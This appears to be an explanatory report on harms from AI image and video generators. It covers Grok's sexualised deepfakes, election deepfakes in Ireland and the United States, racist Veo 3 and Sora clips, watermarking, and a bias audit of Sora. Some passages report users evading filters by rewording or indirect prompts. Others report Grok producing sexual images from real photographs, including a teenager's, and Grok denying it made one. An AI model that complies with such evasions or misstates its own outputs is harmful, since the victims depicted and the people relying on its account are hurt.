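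Months later, Grok still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, which summarises another WIRED investigation. WIRED also found fully explicit videos of women who appeared to be synthetic. Users got past the filters by describing scenes indirectly. Researchers told WIRED, however, that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people.

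The problem extends beyond Grok. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before (IWF, 2026). It placed 65% of them in its most severe category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI. The charity doesn't attribute the rise to Grok, and its totals are minimums because they include only what its analysts found.

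### Who the victims were

Most of the people in Grok's images were probably not famous, since Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in only 6% of his sample. Of the images that showed people in minimal clothing, 81% depicted women. The median apparent age in the sample was 22.5 for women and 31.5 for men. In *Grok’d*, the Centre for Information Resilience reports that 72% of the 1,625 abusive requests it collected on one day in January concerned women. Of the requests about women, 98% were sexualised, compared with 66% of those about men. These percentages cover only requests that the group had already judged abusive.

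Victims describe humiliation and a loss of control over their own image. One woman told the BBC she felt "dehumanised and reduced into a sexual stereotype", Dawn reported in *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that many victims said X had not answered their complaints and had left the images online. A South Carolina woman says in court filings reported by KQED that she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January and found an altered version the next day. In the class action described by Tech Policy Press (2026), a plaintiff called Doe alleges that X refused to remove the picture and that Grok denied making it.

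Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, says it sees long-term effects on survivors' mental health from every form of intimate image abuse. Such accounts show what harm is possible, but not how many of Grok's victims suffered it or for how long. They also show that an image can do harm without deceiving anyone. The finance worker at Arup lost money because he believed the people on the call were real. On X, the instruction to undress a woman often appeared directly above the result, so readers knew the picture was fake, but it could still humiliate her.

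Some users chose their targets by religion or ethnicity. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* (2026) describes an account with more than 180,000 followers whose owner told Grok to remove the headscarves of three Muslim women and put them in revealing party clothes. The result received over 700,000 views. The owner then boasted that Grok "makes Muslim women look normal". Users also targeted well-known women who wear a hijab by replying to the women's posts. These users discriminated intentionally, and the company supplied the software that carried out their requests.

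Noelle Martin, a lawyer who researches deepfake abuse, told WIRED that manipulated intimate images have affected women of colour disproportionately. That may well be true of Grok, but none of the large samples can be used to test it, because CCDH, the Times and AI Forensics did not publish figures by race or religion. Their definitions would also exclude some of the abuse. An edit that removes a hijab and leaves the woman in an ordinary dress may violate her deeply without being "sexualised" under CCDH's definition, and many laws on sexual images would not cover it either.

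### Blocks, investigations and a finding in Canada

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January, within days of the limit to paying users. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and Ofcom, Britain's online platform regulator, opened one on 12 January. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. It later began its own investigation, as did Japan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Britain's data protection regulator was also investigating by early February, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers UK Investigation* (2026).

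On 11 June 2026, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) concluded that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the image tool without proper safeguards. According to Mondaq, the companies did not finish assessing the tool's privacy risks until March 2026, eight months after they launched Grok Imagine. This is stronger evidence about their conduct than the image counts are, because it concerns what they did before the abuse began. xAI accepted some of the commissioner's recommendations, BetaKit reported in *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

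### Laws on images and laws on tools

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including synthetic ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within two days of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. It was not yet in force when the January images appeared, and an image can spread within hours, before the deadline passes. According to Engadget, CCDH found that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children were still publicly accessible in posts on 15 January, and that other images remained available at their direct addresses after X had taken down the posts.

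The Act does not regulate the generator itself. Levy and Ortutay explain in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (2026) that most American deepfake laws penalise the people who make the images, not the makers of the tools. But in May 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban nudification technology (software that makes fake nude images of real people) on websites and apps. The penalty is $500,000 per violation.

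xAI sued in July, days before the law was due to take effect. It accepts that the state may prohibit the distribution of nonconsensual nude images. But it argues that the law also bans constitutionally protected pictures, including those whose subjects consented, and defines "intimate part" so broadly that it covers parts of the body people routinely show in public. It also objects that a company gets no protection for honest efforts to prevent abuse. The consent argument has some force, because software that receives a photograph usually can't tell who is in it or what that person agreed to. A generator could solve this by refusing all nude edits of real people, but it would then refuse lawful ones as well.

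In Texas, the person in a nudified image can sue a website or app owner who knew that the person had not consented, or who failed to take the image down promptly after being told. This protects companies more than Minnesota's law does, but it puts more of the burden on victims, who must often find the image first.

When the Grok images appeared, British law banned sharing intimate images without consent, including edited ones. That offence, in force since January 2024, did not cover making the images, according to 3PB's *Grok around and find out. Or not*. Parliament had passed measures against creating or requesting such images, but Refuge complained in January that they were not yet in force. The Home Office promised to outlaw nudification tools, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

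X is a very large platform under the EU's Digital Services Act, so it must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and gender-based violence. AI Forensics noted in January that Grok's own app and website fell outside that law. The EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on synthetic content, but these marks do not stop an obviously fake picture from humiliating the woman it shows. AI Forensics also criticised an EU directive on violence against women for making wide distribution a condition of the offence. Under such a rule, a man who makes explicit videos of a colleague but does not share them commits no crime.

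### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

Several plaintiffs sued before the two states did. A class action began in California in January, and Baltimore sued xAI in March, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Ashley St. Clair, who had sued over images of herself, faced a countersuit for money. Her lawyer told the San Mateo Daily Journal that she had never before seen a defendant do this.

On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits against SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, and several related companies. Both suits rely on consumer protection law and allege that the companies promoted Grok and X as safe while knowing that the safeguards were weak. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Oregon also alleges that releasing the tool in that condition was itself an unlawful trade practice. The states do not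 have to prove that each image was illegal, because their cases depend on what the companies promised and knew.

Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate testing before release, filtering of prompts and outputs, and independent evaluation. It singles out "spicy" mode for turning generated images into sexualised clips. It also cites a rise in reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to the national clearing house, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (2026). That increase is ambiguous, since a company also files more reports when it searches more thoroughly. Oregon makes a more telling allegation about the quality of the reports, which is that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 that xAI submitted from 2025 onwards initially contained enough information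 for investigators to act on.

Virginia seeks up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon law allows up to $25,000. The totals would depend on what the courts count as a violation, and Oregon wants each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic to count separately. Both states also want court orders against further violations. These could matter more than the money if they specify how Grok must handle photographs of real people.

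SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without their consent have "no place on X or in Grok". It blamed users who broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had promptly tightened protections, and that it screens every prompt and output and reports offenders to the police.

The claim of circumvention fits the indirect prompts WIRED found in mid-2026 better than it fits the events of January. AI Forensics concluded that users needed only simple, direct requests. The company and the researchers may partly be describing different pictures, since the company refers to explicit images and much of what the researchers counted was swimwear or underwear. But Bouchaud also recorded Grok complying with a plainly worded, openly sexual request about a teenager's photograph.

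## Deepfakes in the 2025 Irish and 2026 US elections

A fake video of a candidate can wrong the candidate and mislead voters. In October 2025, someone using an anonymous account in Ireland falsely announced that the leading presidential candidate, Catherine Connolly, had dropped out. During the 2026 midterm campaign in the United States, parties and political groups openly paid to show fakes of their opponents, including James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Connolly and Talarico both won, but their victories are weak evidence of how much the fakes influenced voters.

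### A false withdrawal in Ireland

On the evening of Tuesday 21 October, three days before the vote, an account called RTÉ News AI posted what looked like a bulletin from RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. In the video, as described by The Irish Times, a synthetic version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin reported that Connolly had withdrawn. A synthetic Connolly then ended her campaign "with great regret", and a voice in an invented crowd called "No, Catherine." A fake of RTÉ's political correspondent said that Friday's vote would not take place and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically.

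The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation, and an Irish partner had been collecting AI-generated posts about the election. According to ISD's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025), most of the 43 posts were low quality, but this video had none of the usual garbled text or badly synchronised speech. In the BBC's *'Disgraceful' deep-fake AI video condemned by presidential candidate*, Alan Smeaton, a computing professor, pointed out slightly exaggerated lip movements and a faint aura around one reporter. He thought the script was a better clue. Humphreys could not have won by default, because a third candidate, Jim Gavin, had stopped campaigning but was still on the ballot paper.

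Ireland's Electoral Commission noticed the video that evening and immediately flagged it to the platforms through channels agreed in advance, RTÉ reported. Facebook still left it online for almost 12 hours. Facebook's owner, Meta, says it typically removes deepfakes within seconds, according to The Irish Post. Meta took down the account on Wednesday, after the Irish Independent newspaper contacted the company. YouTube still had similar videos up that morning but later removed the video and the channel. ISD found that the YouTube copy had an AI label, unlike the Facebook copy.

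Published view counts differ. The Irish Times reported almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares before Facebook removed the video. The Journal reported more than 160,000 Facebook views for what appears to be the same video, and The Irish Post reported nearly 200,000 for several videos combined. The higher figures may include copies or come from a later count, but none of the outlets explains the difference. All three figures are for views, so a person who watched twice would be counted twice.

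The same account had earlier posted fake videos in which RTÉ journalists appeared to claim that voters had spoilt more than half of all ballots. They stayed up for days. EDMO Ireland, part of a European network that monitors disinformation, recorded 177 posts or accounts that seemed to break the platforms' own rules during the election period. It could flag them under a voluntary scheme, but the platforms had no duty to respond and rarely acted, according to the Irish Examiner's *Social media firms seldom acted on reports of disinformation*.

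### Paid fakes in the American midterms

The anonymous Irish forger needed viewers to believe the bulletin, but American campaigns can benefit from a deepfake even when viewers know it is fake, because an invented scene can still ridicule an opponent or make an accusation memorable. The campaigns must also name themselves in their advertisements, which makes their use of deepfakes easier to count.

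The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published running totals during the campaign. The figures below come from its May report *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, its September update *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and, for October, eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026).

| Advertisements made or altered with AI | May 2026 | 4 September | Late October |
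|---|---|---|---|
| Number identified | 33 | 164 | 220 |
| Estimated spending | about $20 million | just under $80 million | over $137 million |
| From Republican or allied sponsors | 70% | 80% | 81% |
| With an AI disclaimer | 48% | 31% | 27% |

The project had found less than $50,000 of spending to promote AI-generated ads in the 2024 election cycle. Soon after the 2026 vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a final total of $187 million. This is still less than 2% of all campaign advertising spending, which the tracking firm AdImpact put at more than $10 billion in October, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026).

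Deck also reported that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. This figure is hard to reconcile with the October count, in which about 42 of the 220 came from other sponsors. For those 42 to make up only 10%, the total would have had to reach 420, with all 200 new advertisements coming from Republican-affiliated groups. The 90% may instead refer to spending, or to a list compiled by different rules.

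The project's staff found advertisements by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and looking for signs of AI in the footage. These methods easily find advertisements with disclaimers but may miss well-made ones without them, so the true share without disclosure was probably higher than the 73% in the October count. The fall in disclosure since May is less certain because it could partly reflect reviewers getting better at spotting unlabelled AI advertisements. The count covers any use of AI, including in advertisements that did not falsely depict anyone.

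In September, 69% of the advertisements had no disclaimer, and they accounted for 78% of the spending. Based on these shares, advertisements without a disclaimer cost an average of about $550,000 each, and those with one about $350,000. If spending is a fair guide to exposure, voters were even less likely to see a disclaimer than the number of advertisements suggests.

One advertisement, labelled as made with AI, attacked Abdul El-Sayed, a Muslim Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan. It showed him laughing over a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11", and included a fake family photograph with four veiled women. A political action committee aligned with Senator Ted Cruz made the video and reported spending more than $92,000 on advertising against El-Sayed. Despite the label, the video linked his religion to terrorism, which is a representational harm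 to other Muslims as well as to El-Sayed.

### How the Talarico fakes mixed truth and invention

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an advertisement in which a lifelike deepfake of Talarico spoke to the camera for more than a minute. CNN's Dale noted that no earlier fake from the party's national campaign organisation had shown a candidate talking so realistically for so long. The deepfake read out posts that Talarico had written on X, but he had never delivered them in that voice or with those expressions.

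In June, Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, released six AI-generated advertisements about Talarico. In *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, Tuquero (2026) compared them with what he had said. One showed him rolling out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome" at the border while armed men cheered, but left out the lock from his call for a "giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". Another showed him in a dress, singing that "changing the gender of all your offspring" was among his favourite things, although he had said in an interview that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

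The Citizens for Sanity advertisements had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so fewer people than that must have seen them. Later, a video from the campaign of Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, showed Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis with lines based on his past remarks. An AI notice appeared 20 seconds into the video, Dale Leal noted, so anyone who scrolled away before then did not see it.

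A fact-checker can reject the claim about children's gender fairly easily, because it contradicts Talarico's stated position. The March advertisement is harder to judge. Its sponsors could say that they quoted him accurately, but the committee invented his tone and expression, which affect how people interpret the words. An ordinary attack advertisement might have shown the same posts as text and let viewers imagine the tone.

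### What the results can and cannot show about votes

The effect of a fake is the difference between the actual election result and the result without the fake, which nobody can observe. A candidate on course for 56% of the vote might get 54% after a damaging fake and still win comfortably. A fake could also help its target by provoking sympathy or donations. The target's victory therefore doesn't show whether the fake hurt, helped or had no effect.

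The size of a deepfake's audience sometimes sets a rough limit on its effect. Connolly led Humphreys by 38% to 20% in a poll published the week before the vote. ISD reported 213,738 invalid ballots, close to 13% of the total, which implies that about 1.65 million people voted. If each of the 160,000 views came from a different Connolly supporter and one in ten of them stayed at home, she would have lost 16,000 votes, or about 1% of the ballots. The fake was therefore very unlikely to make her lose the election, but it could have stopped thousands of people from voting.

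No similar limit can be set on the effect of the Talarico fakes. They circulated for months, and voters saw them among many other messages. Advertisers spent more than $112 million on the Texas Senate race in just under three weeks of September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Polls taken before and after a fake cannot separate its effect from that of other events in the same days. Comparing people who saw it with people who didn't cannot isolate the effect either, because campaigns choose their audiences and users share videos with like-minded people.

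A campaign could solve this by dividing similar districts at random, running the fake in half of them and comparing the official results. To separate the effect of the fabrication from that of the accusation, it would need a third group of districts that received the same accusation in an ordinary advertisement. A researcher could run a similar experiment in a survey, then ask participants a week or two later how they planned to vote.

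Detecting a small effect requires a very large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change *d* in vote share, a simple two-group survey needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people in each group, where *p* is the candidate's share. If *p* is 50% and *d* is one percentage point, this is about 39,000 people per group. A one-point change can decide a close race, but few experiments are large enough to detect it, so most researchers instead measure whether people believe a video.

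In October, researchers at New York University's Center on Tech Policy judged that such advertisements were probably better at mobilising voters or raising money than at changing which candidate people chose, eNCA reported. They made this judgement before the election, so it was not based on measured results. If they are right, an experiment that asked only about candidate choice would miss most of the effect, and researchers would also need turnout and donation records. Deck's post-election figures cover sponsors' spending but do not measure its effect.

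### Recognising fakes, heeding warnings and doubting real footage

Experiments can more easily establish whether people recognise generated video. Participants in the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues were 60% accurate overall. They identified 79% of clips animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 model had generated from text. The experiment can't show whether the method or the model caused the difference, because each method used a different model and contributed only six clips. The participants also watched without sound, so they could not check whether a voice matched the lips.

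The same people classified 36% of the genuine clips, and just over half of the genuine nature scenes, as generated. Widespread suspicion may therefore lead voters to dismiss authentic evidence. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts worried about this happening in the midterms.

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons on recognizing deepfakes or to no lesson. The lessons included written tips, examples of common errors and practice with feedback. Participants then judged 15 images. The lessons improved recognition of fakes by up to 13 percentage points and did not reduce trust in real images, as some earlier training had. But the experiment used only still images, and lessons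 about visual errors will become less useful as generators make fewer of them.

A deepfake may influence people even when they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Some participants first received an explicit warning that it was fake. Many of them still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning. Each of the three experiments had fewer than 300 participants, and the person shown confessing was a stranger to them. Voters already have opinions about a well-known politician, so a labelled fake might influence them less. Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption that the notice in Paxton's advertisement made it harmless.

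Politicians can also benefit from calling genuine footage fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. According to PolitiFact, Donald Trump falsely said during the 2024 campaign that AI had generated a montage of his gaffes and a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on whether such denials work. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by a hypothetical response from the politician. When the scandal was reported in text, falsely calling the report misinformation raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did.

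Those denials were largely ineffective when participants had seen the scandal on video. But Schiff and colleagues ran the experiments before convincing video generators became widely available, so their participants had better reason than voters in 2026 to trust a recording over a written report. Repeating the experiments with current viewers would show whether such denials are still largely ineffective against video.

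### Labelling and election law

No US federal law requires campaigns to disclose AI in political advertisements. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws covering such advertisements, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Most of these laws require a disclaimer, and some prohibit certain deepfakes. Texas bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, but the fakes of Talarico appeared in March and June, months before that period. The Texas Tribune (2026) described a Texas bill that would have required disclosure in political advertisements, but the bill did not become law.

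Enforcement tends to come after the vote. In July, OPB (2026) reported that Oregon's secretary of state was investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican candidate for Congress, had broken the state's two-year-old disclosure law with a series of AI videos. By then he had lost the primary. A penalty might deter later candidates, but it can't correct what voters believed when they voted.

The laws are also vulnerable under the First Amendment, which strongly protects political speech, including satire and many false statements. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued over California's law against deceptive election deepfakes. A federal judge struck down the law in August 2025 because it violated free speech. He had noted earlier in the case that the label the law required on a parody would have filled the entire screen. He also rejected a companion law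 that required large platforms to block or label such videos, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

Citizens for Sanity could make a similar argument about the singing Talarico, since parodying a well-known song is a familiar form of political mockery. The March advertisement would pose a different problem for a law against false statements, because its words were genuine. A fake like the Irish one has a much weaker claim to protection, because it gave voters false information about whether an election would take place and had no satirical point that a label would have spoiled.

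Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies in all member states, requires providers of generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to their output. People who use these systems to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, though satirical and artistic works need only a disclosure that does not interfere with the viewer's enjoyment. The disclosure duty does not apply to personal, non-professional use, so it may not cover an individual who makes a political fake at home.

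The Act's labelling requirement was not yet enforceable when the Connolly video appeared. *Explaining deepfake* (Rijo, 2026) describes the EU requirement as binding by September 2026. It should affect identifiable campaigns and companies most, because a regulator can fine them. The Irish forger hid behind an account name and wanted viewers to take the bulletin for real news, so a duty to label it would probably have made little difference. A machine-readable mark could help a platform find such a video without the forger's cooperation, if the mark survives editing and the platform checks for it.

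Irish authorities had few powers of their own. The media regulator reminded Meta of its duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to protect elections. The Electoral Commission could request the video's removal but not compel it. Parliament had passed a law in 2022 to let the commission investigate and combat election disinformation, but ISD found that the relevant part was still not in force on polling day.

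## Racist videos and racial associations in Veo 3 and Sora

In 2025, people used Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora to make racist clips, some of which drew millions of views on TikTok. Like the sponsors of the advertisement about Abdul El-Sayed, these people chose the stereotypes they used. But a text-to-video model can also add a racial association that nobody requested. A company can screen requests for slurs and insults, but a request for "a video of a lawyer" contains neither, so researchers have to look for such associations in the videos.

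### Racist clips made on request

Google released Veo 3 on 20 May 2025. Six weeks later, Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop* (2025), a report by a progressive American watchdog group, described about two dozen racist, antisemitic or anti-immigrant clips that users had apparently made with it. Many depicted Black people as monkeys, for example wrecking a restaurant or fleeing from the police. The most popular clip had 14.2 million views and showed a white police officer spotting a Black person and opening fire. Others mocked South Asian and Jewish people or showed drivers running over protesters. In another, a man presented a Nazi concentration camp as if filming a cheerful video diary.

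Media Matters inferred that the clips were made with Veo 3. No shot ran longer than eight seconds, Veo 3's limit, and the clips had a "Veo" label, a related hashtag or caption, or errors such as gibberish text. Digital Watch's *TikTok struggles to stop the spread of hateful AI videos* treats the label as confirmation, but anyone can add that label to a video. Media Matters found that offensive clips reached large audiences, but because it searched specifically for such clips, its findings don't show how often people used Veo 3 to make them.

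Many of these clips were not deepfakes in the strict sense, because nobody would mistake a monkey driving a car for real footage. They still do representational harm to a whole group. Media Matters compares them to the racist cartoons of earlier periods, which also spread their message without looking real. The comments suggest that viewers understood the message. One, with more than 2,000 likes, joked that even AI had "black fatigue".

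TikTok said it had banned more than half of the accounts before Media Matters published its report. In October 2025 The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found more racist AI videos on the platform. Five appeared to have a Veo watermark, but for most of the videos it was unclear which tool the makers had used. Google replied that it had clear policies for its products and that its tools would keep improving at reflecting them.

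### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

OpenAI's Sora app let users record themselves and decide who else could put them in a video, but it had no comparable protection for the dead. Within three weeks of the launch on 30 September 2025, users had made realistic clips of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and acting out racial stereotypes, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*. On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate jointly announced a block on further videos of him.

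OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that families should ultimately control how others use a relative's likeness. King's daughter Bernice, a lawyer and minister, replied that many of the clips "never rose to the level of free speech", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*. He also noted that OpenAI had not explained who would count as a historical figure, or whether each family would have to make its own request.

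OpenAI's argument has some merit, because a family veto could also stop a satirist or a documentary maker with a serious purpose. Some states nevertheless give families legal control. In California, heirs own the rights to a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death. But these remedies only protect identifiable people, so a user blocked from generating a video of King robbing a shop could still request one of an unnamed Black man doing it.

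Sora's filters for false news were also weak, and rewording a refused request often got past them. NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora* describes a test in which analysts requested videos of 20 false claims that were circulating online. Sora produced 11 on the first attempt. After the analysts rephrased the refused requests up to twice, it produced five more, for a total of 16.

### The invented food-aid recipients

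The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP, helps about 42 million Americans buy food. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, as the Trump administration withheld payments, fake videos of recipients spread across social media. KFF's *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients* reports that most showed Black women arguing with shop staff, stealing, or boasting about living on benefits. News reports connected the videos with the "welfare queen", the 1980s stereotype of a Black woman who cheats the benefits system. But White people are the largest group of recipients, and more than 98% of recipients were eligible.

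In the best-documented clip, a television reporter appeared to interview a woman who sold $2,000 worth of food stamps for $1,200 to $1,500 in cash, which would have been a crime. According to AfroTech, a TikTok post of the clip gained nearly 500,000 views before it disappeared. Neither woman existed, and a veteran of an Atlanta news station did not recognise the reporter when Duke (2025) showed them the clip for the fact-checking site Lead Stories.

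Nearly two-thirds of the more than 3,000 people who commented on the TikTok video responded as if it were real, according to a New York Times analysis published in The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). Hundreds called the woman a criminal, some in openly racist terms. The Times used AI tools to help classify the comments and could not establish whether fake accounts had taken part. If AfroTech's view count is for the same post, the number of commenters was about 0.6% of the number of views. People who believed the clip had more reason to write an angry comment, so the share of all viewers who were fooled may have been much lower than two-thirds.

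Similar clips fooled Fox News. On 31 October its website published a story headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown", according to TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints*. Online commenters pointed out that AI had generated the videos, and Fox rewrote the story. Futurism quotes the new editor's note, in which Fox admitted reporting on apparently AI-generated videos "without noting that". Techdirt objected that the new version kept the old web address and timestamp, which made it look as if the story had always been about the fakes' popularity. Fox later removed the article.

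The clips could also contribute to allocative harm, since KFF notes that politicians have used the same false story to justify cutting aid. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business — and a political tool* reports that the videos seemingly turned commenters against the programme. The comments can't establish this because they don't show what the commenters thought beforehand. Some viewers didn't need persuading, including one who told others that a video was fake but still encouraged them to share it because it supported the viewer's existing beliefs about SNAP fraud.

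### How payment for views rewards outrage

TikTok and other platforms pay some users according to how many views, comments and shares their posts receive. Insults and corrections count as comments just as praise does, so a clip that makes people furious can earn more than one they mildly enjoy. Rianna Walcott, who studies Black communication and technology, described the SNAP videos to Axios as "outrage farming". Their makers may have had racist motives, but the payments would also attract someone who only wanted money.

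Generated video makes this business cheap. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, Sora's app gave users about five free ten-second videos a day, so a person could post 100 clips in 20 days and make a profit if only one succeeded. If a platform paid 50 cents per 1,000 views, a clip with 500,000 views would earn $250. If the platform removed that clip after 450,000 views, its maker would still have earned $225, unless the platform withheld the money.

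Some accounts earn money in other ways. Tell MAMA, a British group that monitors anti-Muslim hatred, cites the Bureau's finding that some accounts behind racist videos sold products. In March 2026 TikTok banned about 20 accounts that used sexualised, AI-generated Black women to promote explicit content, according to the OECD's *TikTok and Instagram Ban Accounts for Unlabeled, Exploitative AI-Generated Black Female Avatars* (2026). Neither Axios nor Media Matters reports what any one racist clip earned, so it is unclear how strong the financial incentive is.

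Alon Yamin, who runs the detection company Copyleaks, told the Times that platforms had no financial reason to restrict such videos while users kept clicking on them. Yamin has a commercial interest in the problem, but his point has some independent support. *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, November 2026) described a test by the Nexus Project, an antisemitism research group. On a new Instagram account, the first result for "synagogue" was an AI-generated rabbi welcoming the Antichrist, with over a million views. After watching antisemitic videos for less than an hour, the researchers found that nearly everything Instagram recommended was antisemitic.

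### Visible marks, hidden watermarks and signed metadata

A provenance mark shows where a file came from or that AI made it. The simplest kind is visible. Each Sora video had a moving label with Sora's name, and many Veo clips have a small "Veo" in the corner. Viewers can see these marks without special software, but a forger can crop them, blur them or pay one of several companies to remove them.

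A hidden watermark changes the picture too slightly for anyone to notice. In a simple version, the generator raises or lowers the brightness of each pixel by one level out of 256, following a secret pattern that looks random. To test a frame, a detector with the same pattern measures how far each pixel is from average brightness, multiplies the difference by +1 where the pattern raises brightness and −1 where it lowers it, and averages over the frame. Without a watermark, the positive and negative values almost cancel. If brightness typically varies by 40 levels and the frame has a million pixels, the average will usually be within about 40/√1,000,000 = 0.04 of zero. With the watermark it will be close to 1, which almost never happens by chance.

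Modern systems use neural networks to add and read the signal, but they also spread it thinly over many pixels, so it can survive moderate cropping and compression. Heavy editing may still destroy it. Viewers can't see the watermark and usually don't have the detector, so it helps them only if the platform checks for it and adds a label.

Signed metadata is a record attached to the video file. The generator computes a short digital fingerprint of the video, adds information such as the tool and the date, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the company signed the record and that nobody has altered the video since. This is stronger evidence of origin than the word "Veo" in a corner, but it is very easy to lose. A screen recording creates a new file without the record, and some platforms discard metadata when users upload a video, so a missing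 record does not show that a video is real.

Sora put both visible and machine-readable marks on its videos, yet many people believed the videos were real. Duke found that copies of the food-stamp interview spread to other platforms without an AI disclaimer, although the original channel was open about inventing its videos. YouTube used the machine-readable marks to add a small label to Sora videos, but the Times found dozens there without one. Labels can also appear after millions of people have watched a video.

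People can believe a fake video is real even when its watermark is intact. The Times describes a clip that seemed to show a man in India cooking biryani with water from a gutter, one of several AI videos that denigrated Muslims. It had a Sora watermark, and its creator said that AI had made it, but accounts on X and Facebook shared it as real. People scrolling on a phone may miss a small logo or not know that Sora is a video generator. A plainer label might have corrected some of them, but it would have made no difference to anyone who knowingly shared a fake. The experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky also suggests that a video can influence even viewers who believe a warning about it.

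OpenAI told the Times that Sora was one of dozens of similar tools, many of which had no safeguards. If viewers learn to expect a mark on every generated video, an unmarked fake from one of those tools may seem more convincing.

### How VEAT measures associations in Sora

In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) audited the original Sora model, the predecessor of Sora 2, for associations that users had not requested. They typed prompts into Sora's website and collected 3,660 five-second videos, in 122 sets of 30. For videos of people, the prompt was "A video of the face of a/an ___ on a gray background", with a group, name, occupation or award in the blank. The plain setting reduced the influence of scenery, but few users would ask for such a video.

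They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts a picture into a long list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP learned from captioned pictures to produce similar embeddings for pictures with similar content. Sun and colleagues took one frame every quarter of a second and averaged the 20 resulting embeddings into one per video. Averaging discards the order of the frames, which matters little for a nearly motionless face but would be a problem for a chase or a fight.

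VEAT, the Video Embedding Association Test, compares these embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For the pleasant set, Sun and colleagues generated videos from words such as "love", "health" and "friend". For the unpleasant set they used words such as "murder", "filth" and "grief". The association score of a video is:

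*s* = average similarity to the pleasant videos − average similarity to the unpleasant videos

If a face video has an average similarity of 0.230 to the pleasant set and 0.200 to the unpleasant set, its score is 0.030. To compare two groups of people, VEAT calculates an effect size:

*d* = (average *s* in group 1 − average *s* in group 2) / standard deviation of *s* over both groups

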